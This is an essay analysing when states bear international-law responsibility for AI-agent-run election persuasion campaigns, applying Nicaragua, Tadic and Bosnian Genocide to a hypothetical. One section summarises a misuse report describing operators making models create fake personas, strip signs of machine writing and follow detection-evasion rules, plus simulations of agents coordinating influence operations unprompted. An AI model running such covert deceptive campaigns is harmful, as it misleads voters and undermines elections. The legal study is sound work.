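# When autonomous AI persuasion campaigns could engage state responsibility under international law

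## What state responsibility requires and how AI persuasion campaigns are run

The law of state responsibility determines when a state must answer for breaking its international obligations and what it then owes the states it has wronged. The same rules apply to influence operations, border incidents and broken treaties. An influence operation is an organised effort to change a target population's opinions or behaviour, often while hiding who is behind it. Governments ran such operations long before AI, and until recently they needed troll farms, which are offices of people paid to post under false names. Some states and their contractors now give much of that work to AI agents, which are programs built on language models that plan and carry out tasks over many steps without a person directing each one.

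Lawyers judge these campaigns mainly by general rules. The most important are the Articles on State Responsibility (the ILC Articles), which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of jurists, adopted in 2001. Courts and governments widely treat the ILC Articles as stating customary law, the unwritten law that binds all states, although the Articles are not a treaty. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Chinese and European lawyers, cites UN compilations that list 392 references to the Articles in 163 cases between 2001 and January 2016. A compilation of April 2025 adds 88 decisions.

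### Attribution and breach

Under Article 1, every internationally wrongful act of a state entails its responsibility. Article 2 defines such an act as conduct, either an action or an omission, that is attributable to the state and breaches one of its international obligations. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, followed that order in its 1980 judgment on the seizure of the United States embassy in Tehran. It first examined how far the acts were legally Iran's, and then whether they were compatible with Iran's obligations.

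A campaign can have one element without the other. A spy agency may run a campaign that breaks no international rule, and private enthusiasts may do something that would be unlawful if a ministry did it.

The ILC Articles leave the definition of forbidden acts to "primary" rules found elsewhere. For political persuasion, the main primary rule is the ban on intervention, meaning coercive interference by one state in matters that another is entitled to decide freely. Lawyers call these matters the reserved domain, which includes a country's political system and elections. What counts as coercion is disputed, which causes most of the difficulty in establishing a breach.

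In its *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), the International Law Commission declined to make harm to another state a general requirement for state responsibility. Whether harm matters depends on the obligation. If a treaty requires its parties to enact a uniform law, a party that fails to do so has broken the treaty, and the others need not show any loss. The commentary treats fault the same way. Officials' intent does not matter unless the obligation itself contains a mental element, as the ban on genocide does. So a government accused of running a covert campaign cannot defend itself simply by showing that few voters saw the posts, unless the ban on intervention itself requires an effect.

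Nor can a state plead that its own law allowed the campaign. Article 3 rules that out.

A campaign also consists of thousands of small acts, each of which may look trivial. Article 15, in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), covers a breach through a series of acts "defined in aggregate as wrongful". The breach occurs with the act that completes the wrong, and it then extends back to the first act of the series. The article covers only obligations that concern the series as a whole, and it is unclear whether the ban on intervention is one of them. The Government of Canada's official 2022 statement, *International Law applicable in cyberspace*, accepts that a series of cyber activities can violate a neighbouring rule, the one protecting territorial sovereignty, even if no single activity would.

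The International Law Commission wrote in its 2001 commentary that a state cannot act by itself, so every act of a state must involve an action or omission by a person or group. This point matters more now because, as Chen and colleagues warn, automated systems may obscure the human agency on which responsibility has traditionally rested. *Governing AI Agents Globally*, a Just Security article by staff of the non-profit Partnership on AI, states more bluntly that the actions of AI agents are not directly attributable to a state. It adds that responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harms, and the actions of agents may not be foreseeable.

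The commentary requires a human act to be part of the conduct, but a person need not perform every step, and someone always chose to build, pay for or switch on the agents. Neither intent nor foreseeability is a general condition of responsibility, though foreseeability matters when a particular obligation makes it relevant, such as a duty to take reasonable precautions. It remains hard to say how long the chain from a person's decision to a published post can grow before the post is no longer that person's act.

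### The routes to attribution

Attribution works through a closed list. Conduct that fits none of the routes in Articles 4 to 11 is not the state's, however much the state gained from it. Four routes bear on persuasion campaigns:

- Article 4: the conduct of any state organ, such as a ministry, a military unit or an intelligence service, is the conduct of the state.
- Article 5: so is the conduct of a body outside the state apparatus, if domestic law empowers it to exercise governmental authority and it is acting in that capacity.
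- Article 8: so is the conduct of private persons or groups who are in fact acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control.
- Article 11: private conduct becomes the state's if, and to the extent that, the state later acknowledges and adopts it as its own.

The other routes cover organs lent by another state, people who act in place of collapsed authorities, and rebels who later form a government.

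Article 5 applies to a government contractor only if domestic law gives the company some public power, as when a private security firm guards a prison and may detain and discipline inmates. The Commission called this a narrow category. Posting under false names is not obviously such a power, although Chen and colleagues note that the limits of "governmental authority" remain unsettled.

That leaves Article 8 as the basis for attributing most hired firms' conduct to a state. Any one of instructions, direction or control is enough, but it must relate to the specific conduct that the injured state complains of. A state's sympathy, encouragement, funding, tools or toleration is not enough, according to Chen and colleagues. The ICJ and the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia have disagreed since 1999 about how much control is required.

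### Three things people call attribution

Legal attribution means treating conduct as the state's own under the law of state responsibility. Security companies and newspapers usually use the word to mean technical or political attribution. Technical attribution is the forensic work of tracing an operation's origin, methods and infrastructure. Political attribution is a public accusation. A Government of Canada framework document describes it as a political decision to announce that Canada blames a state for "unacceptable malicious cyber activity", a phrase that does not require the activity to be illegal.

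Technical findings supply the evidence for legal attribution, but servers and payment records that lead only to a marketing company do not show whose instructions the company followed. Countermeasures are otherwise unlawful acts that a wronged state may take to make the wrongdoer comply with its obligations. An accusation alone cannot justify them, because they require a prior wrongful act attributable to the target state. A government that only suspects another state can still use retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful response such as expelling diplomats.

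How much proof a government must show is less clear. In its 2022 statement, the Government of Canada said that a state need not publish the basis for an attribution, and that for countermeasures it needs reasonable grounds, not the evidence a court would demand. In the Chinese-European study, the two teams disagreed on whether a burden of proof, in the technical sense, exists outside a court or tribunal. The Chinese team would generally place it on the victim state even in a dispute between two governments, while the European team would limit it to third-party proceedings.

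### How a campaign is built in 2026

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, whose Claude models some operators use. Its threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including nine influence operations. Anthropic can watch a campaign while people are building it but cannot see it once the content is live, so its evidence is stronger on production than on effects. The evidence also covers only operators who chose Claude and were caught.

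To choose targets, operators load census figures, electoral data or scraped social media accounts into a database and use the model to sort people into groups. One commercial platform did this for all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies, looking for divisions over race, religion and royalty. Operators then create personas, with AI-generated profile photographs and invented biographies for fictitious reporters, and sometimes build whole news sites. New accounts often go through a "warm-up" period of ordinary-looking activity before they carry any political message.

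The model then produces content in batches. Operators keep the campaign's doctrine, banned words, approved sources and rules for avoiding detection in memory files, which the model reads before it starts work. Anthropic found doctrine reused almost verbatim across hundreds of sessions. Operators also told the model to remove signs of machine writing, and to remove the names of state outlets from stories before republishing them. Scripts can post the content, in one case from a queue filled long in advance.

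Operators use custom dashboards to count likes and views for each target, though these are the operators' own figures and Anthropic could not verify them. Operators then adjust the content for different audiences and update the memory files. *IO Factory* (2026), a simulation study, models a more automated version of this process. A manager component that the simulated public cannot see assesses the campaign's progress and issues bounded guidance, which other agents turn into posts.

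People still make many of the most important decisions in these campaigns, such as picking the side, signing the contracts and supplying the talking points. In a Kenyan operation, the operators settled the political message before they opened Claude. In an Iranian opposition network, a committee approved material that correctors passed up to managers. Anthropic similarly found that people stayed heavily involved in cyber operations, where they selected targets, made money from what the operations found and reviewed results.

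AI persuasion campaigns often fail to attract an audience. Most of the content Anthropic discovered drew little or no authentic engagement, and it reached furthest when state media broadcast it. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) similarly concludes that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but that it remains unclear whether they influence public opinion.

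### Three degrees of autonomy

Anthropic describes a range of AI autonomy in cyber operations, from a conversational assistant to groups of agents that work for hours or days with minimal supervision. AI persuasion campaigns fit a similar range, with three degrees of autonomy.

At the lowest degree of autonomy, the AI only drafts text. A person supplies the topic and the position to argue, and a person decides what to publish. The Kenyan operator worked this way, ordering posts in batches of fifty. Because a person decides to publish each post, the model differs little from a word processor for legal purposes.

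In the middle degree of autonomy, AI agents run accounts, schedule posts and answer replies, while people approve the output or check it regularly. The Iranian opposition network came close to this. Its shared agent could keep producing content without a person directing each session, but the committee remained in place.

At the highest degree of autonomy, people set an objective and some limits, and AI agents choose the audiences, arguments and timing with little review. Lack of review alone does not put a campaign in this category. A Bangladeshi operation ran with minimal oversight, but its program produced the same fixed batches of headlines and stories each time, so the agent had few choices to make.

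The clearest evidence on agents that do make such choices comes from simulation. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025) simulated a platform on which some agents ran an influence operation and others played ordinary users. Telling the campaign's agents which others shared their goal produced nearly as much coordination as letting them deliberate and vote. This shows that agents can coordinate in ways nobody ordered, but not that any state has run a campaign this way.

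A semi-autonomous campaign is an influence operation in which people set goals and limits while AI agents choose and carry out many of the steps. The term covers the middle and highest degrees of autonomy. The difference between these degrees matters because Article 8 bases attribution on instructions, direction or control over particular conduct. As autonomy increases, a person's orders determine less directly what appears online.

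### State A, firm F and the election in State B

In a hypothetical case, two months before a parliamentary election in State B, the intelligence service of State A hires F, a private marketing company, to weaken a party that wants to end a gas contract with State A. The service names the groups of voters it wants to reach, forbids false statements about when and how to vote, and asks for a weekly report. F's staff turn these instructions into a goal and limits for a group of AI agents. The agents open several hundred accounts that pose as citizens of State B, write and publish posts, answer replies, and adjust their approach based on engagement figures. F's staff glance at a dashboard once a day. No officer of State A sees a post before it appears.

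*Cheap Tricks*, a report by the network analysis company Graphika, cites a January 2023 forecast by researchers at Georgetown University, OpenAI and Stanford that generative AI would draw more actors into influence operations and lead to more outsourcing. In two of Anthropic's cases, a working advertising or marketing firm ran the operation alongside its ordinary business, which gives the paying client deniability. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reported on leaked internal documents suggesting that GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company, was using generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

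The service is an organ of State A, so the contract, the payments and the brief are State A's own conduct under Article 4. The first question is whether those acts could themselves amount to a breach or whether any breach lies in what the accounts did. If it lies in the accounts, the next question is whether F acted on State A's instructions or under its direction or control, when the service set the aim and never saw the posts. It is also unclear whether choices that the agents made, and that no one at F foresaw, are F's conduct at all, and what follows if an agent ignores the limits and tells voters the wrong polling day.

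The other element raises separate questions. The accounts lied about who was speaking, but voters were free to ignore them. Is that coercion of State B, and does the answer change if the party loses by a few thousand votes? If investigators in State B can trace the accounts only to F, does State A, or whichever state hosts F's servers, still have a duty to stop the accounts?

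## Nicaragua v. United States (1986): unlawful intervention and effective control

Much of the law that would decide State A's position comes from Nicaragua v. United States. In the early 1980s the United States paid, armed and trained rebels who were fighting the government of Nicaragua, and in April 1984 Nicaragua sued. The International Court of Justice (1986) held, by large majorities, that the rebels' acts did not count as American acts but that the American support was an unlawful intervention. When a government pays a company to run AI accounts during another country's election, the same questions arise about whether the company's acts count as the government's and whether the government's support is lawful.

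### The contras and the CIA

The Sandinistas, a left-wing movement, took power in Nicaragua in July 1979 after the fall of the dictator Anastasio Somoza. The United States at first gave the new government economic aid but stopped in 1981, citing reports that Nicaragua was helping to arm guerrillas in El Salvador. Small armed bands, mostly former members of Somoza's National Guard, were already operating along the northern border. A Nicaraguan vice-minister told the Court that they mainly stole cattle and killed some civilians. With American help, these bands grew into a rebel army, the contras. According to press reports before the Court, the contras had 500 men in December 1981 and 12,000 in November 1983.

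Edgar Chamorro, a former leader of the main contra group, the FDN, said in a sworn statement that the CIA paid salaries to him and the other directors, delivered weapons, uniforms and radios, passed on intelligence about government troop movements, and chose or approved the group's political leaders. David MacMichael, a former CIA analyst, confirmed published excerpts in which the agency also proposed to build popular support for an opposition front in Nicaragua and to work mainly through non-Americans.

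The CIA managed some other operations much more closely. In early 1984, people it paid mined Nicaraguan harbours on its instructions and under the supervision of American agents. Similar crews attacked ports, oil installations and a naval base, using speedboats and guns that the United States supplied. Chamorro said that the CIA had told the FDN to claim several of these attacks as its own, although the Court regarded his account of them as probably hearsay.

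Nicaragua accused the United States of using force, intervening in its affairs and violating its sovereignty. It also argued that the contras were mercenaries under American command, which would have made every killing and kidnapping they committed attributable to the United States. It claimed direct losses of at least $370.2 million. The United States disputed the Court's jurisdiction, lost on that point in November 1984, and then refused to participate further. In its earlier filings, it had defended its support for the contras as collective self-defence of Nicaragua's neighbours. The Court examined that defence anyway and rejected it, partly because El Salvador had not publicly claimed to be under armed attack, or asked for help on that ground, until August 1984.

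Because of a US reservation to its jurisdiction, the Court could not rule on breaches of the UN Charter. It therefore decided most of the case under customary law, which made the judgment a general authority on intervention.

### What makes an intervention unlawful

The International Court of Justice found that customary international law bans one state from intervening in another's affairs, although the UN Charter does not spell out this ban. An important part of the Court's evidence was the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on Principles of International Law concerning Friendly Relations and Co-operation* (1970). Assembly resolutions do not normally bind states, but the Court treated this one as evidence of what states believed the law to be. The United States had dismissed a similar declaration in 1965 as a statement of political intention, but it made no such remark about the 1970 text.

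The Declaration denies every state the right to intervene, directly or indirectly and for any reason, in another's internal or external affairs. It forbids economic, political or other measures that coerce a state into "the subordination of the exercise of its sovereign rights", and it forbids states to "organize, assist, foment, finance, incite or tolerate" subversive, terrorist or armed activities aimed at the violent overthrow of another government. It also recognises each state's right to choose its political system without interference "in any form".

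From this material the Court took a narrower test with two parts, both of which a claimant must prove:

- The interference concerns the target state's reserved domain. The Court's examples were the choice of a political, economic, social and cultural system and the making of foreign policy.
- The interfering state uses methods of coercion against those choices.

The Court treated free elections as a question of domestic policy, but accepted that a state could bind itself by agreement on how to hold them. The United States Congress had accused the Sandinistas of breaking such a commitment. The Court found that Nicaragua had made only a political pledge, which the United States had no right to enforce. It also found that Nicaragua's choice of ideology could not justify intervention.

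Coercion is much harder to define. The Court said that coercion "defines, and indeed forms the very essence of, prohibited intervention" and is "particularly obvious" when a state uses force or supports armed subversion, but it did not explain what the word means. It had said it would address only the aspects of the rule relevant to the dispute, and a case about mines and guerrillas required little theory of coercion. *The Development of the Principle of Non-Intervention in International Jurisprudence* (Budzianowska, 2025) treats coercion as the legal threshold at which influence becomes unlawful interference. On that view, the judgment left the most important boundary in the rule undefined.

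Nicaragua lost the part of its intervention claim that involved economic pressure alone. The United States had ended its aid, cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90 per cent and, in May 1985, imposed a total trade embargo. Nicaragua argued that these measures together amounted to indirect intervention. The Court rejected this argument in a single sentence without giving reasons, although it found that the embargo breached a 1956 treaty between the two countries. One possible explanation is that states are generally free to choose their trading partners but not to fund an insurgency, though this is a guess.

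The judges also found that the United States intended to coerce Nicaragua's government on matters that were for Nicaragua to decide, and that the contras intended to overthrow it. They saw no need to settle whether the United States shared the contras' aim. On this reasoning, a government accused of running a covert campaign could not defend itself by showing that its aims were more modest than those of the people it supported.

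Helal (2025), in *Intervention, Force & Coercion*, disputes the central place that the Court gave to coercion. He examined the negotiations over three inter-American treaties and two UN declarations, and concluded that states had never understood coercion as the defining element of the ban on intervention. Although this history might support a wider rule that covers hidden meddling of any kind, Helal would count pressure as coercive only if its degree is comparable to the scale and effects of an unlawful threat or use of force, a level that an online campaign would rarely reach. Most of the governments quoted in CCDCOE's *Prohibition of intervention*, part of an online legal toolkit hosted by a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre, follow the Court in treating coercion as necessary.

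### Why the contras' acts were not American acts

Nicaragua's broadest argument was that the contras had no real autonomy. The law could treat them as part of the American government if they depended on the United States completely and it controlled them in every field. The International Court of Justice accepted that, for at least one period, the contras could not have conducted their most significant operations without American support. This dependence made it possible for the United States to control them, but the Court lacked proof that it had actually run the whole force. The contras also kept fighting after Congress stopped military aid in October 1984, which suggested that they were not completely dependent.

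The United States could still have been responsible for particular acts, such as the killings and kidnappings, but the Court required Nicaragua to prove that the United States had effective control of the operations in which they occurred. Lawyers now call this standard effective control. Financing, organising, training, supplying and equipping the contras was not enough to meet it, nor was helping to choose their targets or plan their whole operation, even if the American role was "preponderant or decisive". General control over a heavily dependent force was also insufficient.

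The Court reasoned that contra fighters could have murdered civilians on their own initiative while the United States managed the wider war, so evidence of that management did not show that the United States had "directed or enforced" the murders. The Court therefore did not decide whether the contras had committed the crimes.

The Court had no such difficulty attributing the harbour mining and the speedboat raids to the United States. Nobody proved that American soldiers had taken a direct part in the raids, and the crews were mostly not American, but American agents had planned, directed and supported the attacks. The Court dropped two raids from Nicaragua's list because it saw no evidence of such involvement. In one of them, rebels attacked Managua's airport with a plane that, according to a press report, they had bought from the CIA. The sale was not enough to attribute the raid to the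 United States.

Under this standard, a state can fund most of a war and be responsible for few of the acts of the forces it supports. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later rejected it for organised armed groups and adopted a looser test, overall control. The 1986 result also owed much to the evidence available. The judges found that the contras had planned several operations in close collaboration with American advisers, but repeatedly cited a lack of proof for their conclusions. With the United States absent, they relied heavily on official statements, press reports and a few witnesses. A fuller record might have linked some operations, and the abuses committed in them, to American control.

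### The support as the state's own breach

The United States was still responsible for its own conduct towards Nicaragua, including its dealings with the contras. That conduct was easy to attribute to the state because Congress had approved the money and a government agency had spent it.

The International Court of Justice held that a state intervenes in another's affairs if, in order to coerce it, it supports armed bands there whose purpose is to overthrow the government. By twelve votes to three, the Court found that the United States had committed "a clear breach of the principle of non-intervention" by giving the contras funding, training, weapons, intelligence and logistical support up to the end of September 1984. It held that the United States had to end the breach and make reparation, and left the amount to a later phase of the case.

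Arming and training the contras was both a use of force and an intervention. Sending them money was not a use of force, but the Court considered it "undoubtedly" an intervention, so funding alone can put a state in breach. Humanitarian aid is lawful if the donor gives it to everyone in need, so aid reserved for the contras and their dependents would not have qualified.

The Court also rejected several justifications that a state might offer for a political campaign. An opposition group's request for help cannot justify intervention, because any state could then intervene almost anywhere. States have no general right to support an opposition because its values seem worthy. The United States also could not rely on Nicaragua's alleged meddling in El Salvador. Even if the allegations were true, only the victim states could have taken proportionate countermeasures, and the United States was not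 one of them.

Other rules can also apply directly to a state's support. The Lieber Institute's *Analyzing State Support to Non-State Actors* argues that the duty to respect the Geneva Conventions, the main treaties protecting people in war, bars a state from knowingly supporting a group that uses the support to violate the law of armed conflict. On this reading, the duty applies whether or not the group's violations are attributable to the state. When it considered a CIA handbook, the Court in Nicaragua applied a related duty not to encourage such violations.

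### The CIA's manual on psychological operations

In 1983 the CIA supplied the FDN with a Spanish manual whose title translates as *Psychological Operations in Guerrilla Warfare*. It taught techniques for winning over civilians, enemy troops and the guerrillas themselves, and is the part of the case closest to political persuasion. The manual discouraged indiscriminate violence but advised the guerrillas to "neutralize" judges and officials in front of an assembled crowd, to hire criminals for selected "jobs", and to lead demonstrators into clashes with the authorities so that someone would die and become a martyr.

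According to press reports, a low-level contract employee wrote the manual. The US House Intelligence Committee found that CIA officers should have reviewed it but had not, and blamed negligence rather than intent to break the law. Chamorro said he had arranged for the worst pages to be torn out of about 2,000 copies and replaced.

The International Court of Justice treated the manual as the CIA's work, regardless of who had drafted it or how few of their superiors had read it. The Court considered whether the CIA had encouraged unlawful acts in circumstances that made them likely or foreseeable. It noted that the people responsible for the manual already knew of allegations of contra abuses, since the CIA said it had issued the text to moderate the contras' behaviour. By fourteen votes to one, the Court held that the United States had encouraged acts contrary to general principles of humanitarian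 law, but found no basis for attributing to the United States any such acts that the contras committed.

The manual was unlawful because of its advice on violence. The Court did not find that techniques for winning people's minds are unlawful in themselves, so this part of the ruling offers little support to a state that complains only of propaganda. Nicaragua also submitted a second booklet, an illustrated guide to sabotage, but the Court disregarded it because only newspaper reports linked it to the CIA.

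### State A and firm F

State A's intelligence service paid F, chose the target voters and set the aim. In 1986 the ICJ held that funding, target selection and planning did not give the United States effective control over the contras, and State A's service did less than the CIA had. State B would therefore struggle to show that State A had effective control over any particular post.

F differs somewhat from the contras, though, who were Nicaraguans with their own quarrel and had begun fighting before the CIA arrived. F has no quarrel with anyone in State B and would run no campaign there without the contract. In that respect its staff are more like the crews that the CIA paid to mine the harbours. The important difference is that American agents planned and directed the mining, while nobody in State A's service directs the accounts from day to day. State B's best argument is probably that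 State A ordered the campaign as a whole, so F acted on State A's instructions, which is the ground in Article 8 that does not depend on control. The 1986 judgment does not settle how detailed such instructions must be.

State B could avoid this argument by complaining about State A's own acts: the contract, the payments and the brief. It would not matter if a junior contractor had drafted the brief and no senior officer had read it. After Nicaragua, such acts can be an unlawful intervention even if the recipient's conduct is not attributable to State A. State B would not have to link an officer to a particular post, or establish whether a person or an AI agent wrote it. This helps considerably against a semi-autonomous campaign, because giving the agents more freedom weakens the link between an order and a post but not the link between the state and its payments.

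State B would still have to prove the payment. Nicaragua could cite American budget laws and a president who publicly defended support for the contras. A covert campaign leaves no such public record, and newspaper reports about F's clients might carry no more weight than the reports about the sabotage booklet.

Coercion is an even larger difficulty. The Court found that funding the contras was an intervention, but that funding was unlawful because it supported an armed campaign to overthrow the government. F's accounts threaten nobody, and voters can ignore them. If the campaign is not coercive, it is hard to see how paying for it could be, and in that case State A has not committed a prohibited intervention even if State B can prove the payment with a signed copy of the contract.

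State B can find some support in the judgment. Its election falls within the reserved domain, as does its energy policy, unless a treaty obliges it to keep buying the gas. The Court called coercion "particularly obvious" where force is present, which implies that less obvious kinds exist, and the 1970 Declaration extends to "any other type of measures" that coerce. The embargo counts against State B, because if cutting off all trade was not an intervention, it is difficult to argue that a few hundred false accounts are. That comparison is weakened by the Court's failure to explain its reasons, and by the fact that the embargo was public, whereas the accounts work only if voters do not know who runs them. CCDCOE reports that persuasion or propaganda alone is insufficient under both of the main current definitions of coercion for cyber operations, though lawyers still argue about covert deception.

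The analogy with the contras would be much closer if F's agents incited violence. In a 2021 statement that CCDCOE reproduces, Germany gave the example of a state that seriously disrupts an election by using online disinformation to provoke riots or civil strife. Germany said this might be comparable in scale and effect to supporting insurgents. If State A instructed F to provoke clashes outside polling stations, the instruction would resemble the manual's advice on creating martyrs. In the example, State A asks F to weaken a party through argument and false identities, and the Court never had to decide whether a state may pay for that.

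## Tadić (1999) and the Bosnian Genocide case (2007): overall control or effective control

State B has difficulty tying State A to particular posts because of the effective control test, which not every court has accepted. The ICTY (1999), the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, rejected it for organised armed groups and adopted a looser test, overall control. Under that test, a state can be responsible for a group's actions without having directed the particular operation. The International Court of Justice (2007) then refused to follow the tribunal. The disagreement matters most when a government plans a campaign in outline and leaves a contractor to run it.

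### Why the Yugoslavia tribunal rejected effective control

The tribunal tried individuals and could not rule against states. It reached the question through the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of crimes in the Prijedor district of Bosnia in 1992. Some charges, for "grave breaches" of the Geneva Conventions, applied only in an international war. The Yugoslav army formally withdrew from Bosnia on 19 May 1992, but the Bosnian Serb army kept fighting. If it was fighting on Yugoslavia's behalf, the war was still international.

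The prosecutors argued that the Nicaragua test concerned state responsibility and should not apply in a criminal trial. The appeal judges of the ICTY disagreed. They turned to the general rules on attribution because the law of armed conflict had no criteria of its own for deciding when a group acts for a foreign state. They reasoned that those rules must apply in the same way whether a court is judging a state or a person.

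The judges then said that the purpose of attribution is to stop states from using private people for work that officials may not do and disowning them afterwards. They saw no reason why this should always require a high degree of control, and thought the degree should depend on who does the work.

A state's general authority over one man does not show that it wanted him to kidnap an official or blow up a power station, so the judges in Tadić required specific instructions to commit the act, or public approval afterwards. They applied the same rule to an unorganised crowd, but treated an organised group differently because it has a chain of command and rules that its members normally follow. A state that controls such a group as a whole is therefore responsible for its activities, including those that the state never ordered or had even forbidden.

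Overall control still requires more than money and weapons. The state must also help to coordinate or plan the group's general military activity, though it need not choose targets, plan every operation or order anything unlawful. The judges required more extensive and compelling evidence when a state acts through a group in another state's territory, as the United States did in Nicaragua. They thought control might be easier to establish when the state is a neighbour with territorial ambitions there. They held that the Bosnian Serb army acted for Yugoslavia in 1992.

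The Tadić appeal judges also considered effective control inconsistent with what courts and states had done in practice, and treated this as decisive. The precedents they cited are less convincing than their reasoning, because none is a clear example of a state being held responsible for a foreign armed group for helping with its planning. In the Yeager case, a claims tribunal held Iran responsible for revolutionary guards who forced Americans out of their home in February 1979, but those guards were doing police and customs work that the collapsing official forces could no longer do. The International Law Commission later placed that case under Article 9, which covers people who stand in for absent authorities. In Loizidou, the European Court of Human Rights held Turkey responsible for the authorities in northern Cyprus, where Turkey had a large number of troops. A Düsseldorf court, like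 the Tadić tribunal, was trying a defendant and had to decide whether the Bosnian war was international.

### The International Court's reply

In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed the Muslim men at Srebrenica. Bosnia argued before the International Court of Justice that this genocide was legally the act of Yugoslavia, by then called Serbia and Montenegro. It relied in part on the Tadić judgment.

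Bosnia first argued that the killers were Yugoslav officials, since Belgrade had paid the salaries of some Bosnian Serb officers and handled General Ratko Mladić's promotion in 1994. The judges found that paying the officers did not make them organs of the Yugoslav state, because they took their orders from the Bosnian Serb leadership and exercised its authority.

A group without official status can still count as a de facto state organ. Otherwise, a state could escape responsibility by acting through bodies whose independence was fictitious. The Court required complete dependence, meaning that the group is merely the state's instrument and has no real autonomy. Everything the group does in that capacity then becomes the state's conduct, and the Court said that such findings must be exceptional. The Bosnian Serbs could not have conducted their most significant operations without Yugoslav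 support. However, they had also disagreed with Belgrade over strategy, which the Court took as evidence of limited but real independence.

If a group is not completely dependent on a state, a claimant must show under Article 8 of the ILC Articles that the state gave instructions or exercised effective control for each operation in which the violations occurred. Bosnia objected that genocide can consist of many acts spread over time and space, so the Court should assess control over the operations as a whole. The Court disagreed because the rules of attribution do not change with the nature of the wrong unless a special rule clearly says otherwise. State B would presumably also fail if it argued that a campaign of thousands of trivial posts deserves a looser test.

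The Court found no evidence that Belgrade had ordered the killings. All indications were that members of the Bosnian Serb army's main staff had decided on them without Belgrade's instructions or control. The Court therefore held that the genocide was not attributable to Serbia, but that Serbia had breached its own duty to prevent it (press release, *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide*, 2007).

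The International Court of Justice rejected overall control for several reasons. It relied heavily on the tribunal's findings about who had done what in Bosnia, but did not owe the same deference to its views on state responsibility, which lay outside the tribunal's work. The Court also saw no logical need to use the same test to classify a war and to decide whether a state is responsible for a specific act committed in it, since a state might be involved deeply enough to make the war international without being responsible for that act. It left open whether overall control was the right test for classifying wars. Its main objection was that a state is responsible only for its own conduct, and overall control stretched the connection between the conduct of a state's organs and its responsibility "almost to breaking point".

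Cassese (2007), in *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment*, defended the looser overall control test. He had sat on the Tadić appeal bench and was defending his own work, but his point about evidence was strong. The Court had announced the effective control test in 1986 without citing state practice. He argued that the International Law Commission adopted the test on the authority of that judgment and that the Court then relied on the Commission to show that the test was customary law, a result he found oracular.

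Cassese also thought that effective control conflicts with a principle underlying the whole law of state responsibility, that a state cannot avoid responsibility for harm by using people who are not its officials. The principle is sound, but it does not settle how close the relationship between the state and those people must be. Cassese wanted the United States held responsible for murders by the contras that, he conceded, it had most probably never ordered. The judges in 2007 had the power to decide questions of state responsibility and the Tadić judges did not, so a court hearing State B's claim today would very probably start from effective control.

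### What Article 8 requires

The International Law Commission completed its commentary on Article 8 in 2001, between the two judgments. It noted that the Tadić judges had faced different facts and a different legal question, and said the necessary degree of control should be assessed case by case. The commentary's wording is closer to the International Court's, since it requires the state to have directed or controlled the specific operation.

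Instructions are enough for attribution, even without direction or control. The Commission's typical example is a state that recruits private people as auxiliaries, sends them to a neighbouring country as "volunteers", or gives them a particular mission abroad. Their work need not be governmental, so F's lack of public powers, which defeats a claim under Article 5, does not matter here. Direction and control suggest a more continuous relationship, although courts have tended to treat the two together.

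State ownership of a company is not enough to attribute the company's conduct to the state. If State A owned F, the law would still treat F as separate from the state unless State A used its ownership specifically to bring about the campaign, or F was a mere device for fraud or evasion.

The conduct must also be an integral part of the operation. The Commission excluded acts that were "only incidentally or peripherally associated" with it, meaning acts at its edge, and had escaped the state's direction or control. It used "incidental" in nearly the opposite sense when it discussed people who disobey lawful instructions. There it asked whether the unauthorised act was "really incidental to the mission", meaning that it arose from carrying the mission out, or clearly went beyond it. The state can be responsible if the act was incidental in this second sense.

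The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a non-binding 2017 restatement by independent experts of the law on cyber operations, illustrates the distinction with an example. A company is conducting a cyber operation under a state's effective control when its planned server becomes unavailable, so it switches to a server in another country and thereby violates an obligation owed to that country. The switch is attributable to the controlling state because it served the operation. If the company also uses the server to steal data about a business rival, the theft is not attributable to the state. By the same reasoning, F's replies to voters would be part of its campaign, but selling those voters' details to advertisers as a sideline would not.

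The commentary does not make clear how specific instructions must be. Samuli Haataja reviews the disagreement in a chapter of *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (Liivoja and Väljataga, 2021). The 2007 judgment requires instructions for each operation, but an "operation" might be a whole campaign or a single intrusion. James Crawford, the special rapporteur who completed the ILC Articles, thought that open-ended instructions could be enough, and that a state may be responsible for acts incidental to the task or conceivably within its terms. This view favours State B, because a client who hires a marketing firm rarely specifies individual posts.

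### Four versions of State A's contract

F is not completely dependent on State A, because it has its own management and presumably other clients, and it could have refused the contract. If State A's intelligence service had instead set up F as a shell, supplied all its money and left its staff no decisions of their own, F would be the service's instrument. Its conduct would then be attributable to State A, and State B would not have to prove who ordered what.

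For an ordinary company, the result depends on what State A does beyond paying. In the last column of the table below, I assume that F is the kind of organised group the Tadić judges had in mind.

| What State A does | Instructions | Effective control | Overall control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only pays for a campaign that F had already planned | No | No | No |
| Also sets the themes and dates | Probably | Probably not | Probably |
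| Also approves each message | Yes, for the approved messages | Yes, for the approved messages | Yes |
| Sets a goal, pays, and leaves F's agents to act | Arguable | No | Doubtful |

Payment alone does not meet any of the tests. If State A gave F a grant when F was going to attack the party anyway, State A did not instruct F to do anything. But if F acted only because State A ordered and paid for the campaign, the order is an instruction, even if it is short.

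The choice between the two courts' tests begins to matter when State A's involvement extends to themes and dates. State A is then helping to plan and coordinate F's activity, which is roughly what overall control requires. It probably lacks effective control, because the International Court held in 1986 that helping to plan the contras' operations did not meet that standard. On these facts, a claimant before the International Court would do better to argue that F acted on State A's instructions. The original contract between State A and F, which included target audiences, a ban on false voting information and weekly reports, is close to this version of the facts.

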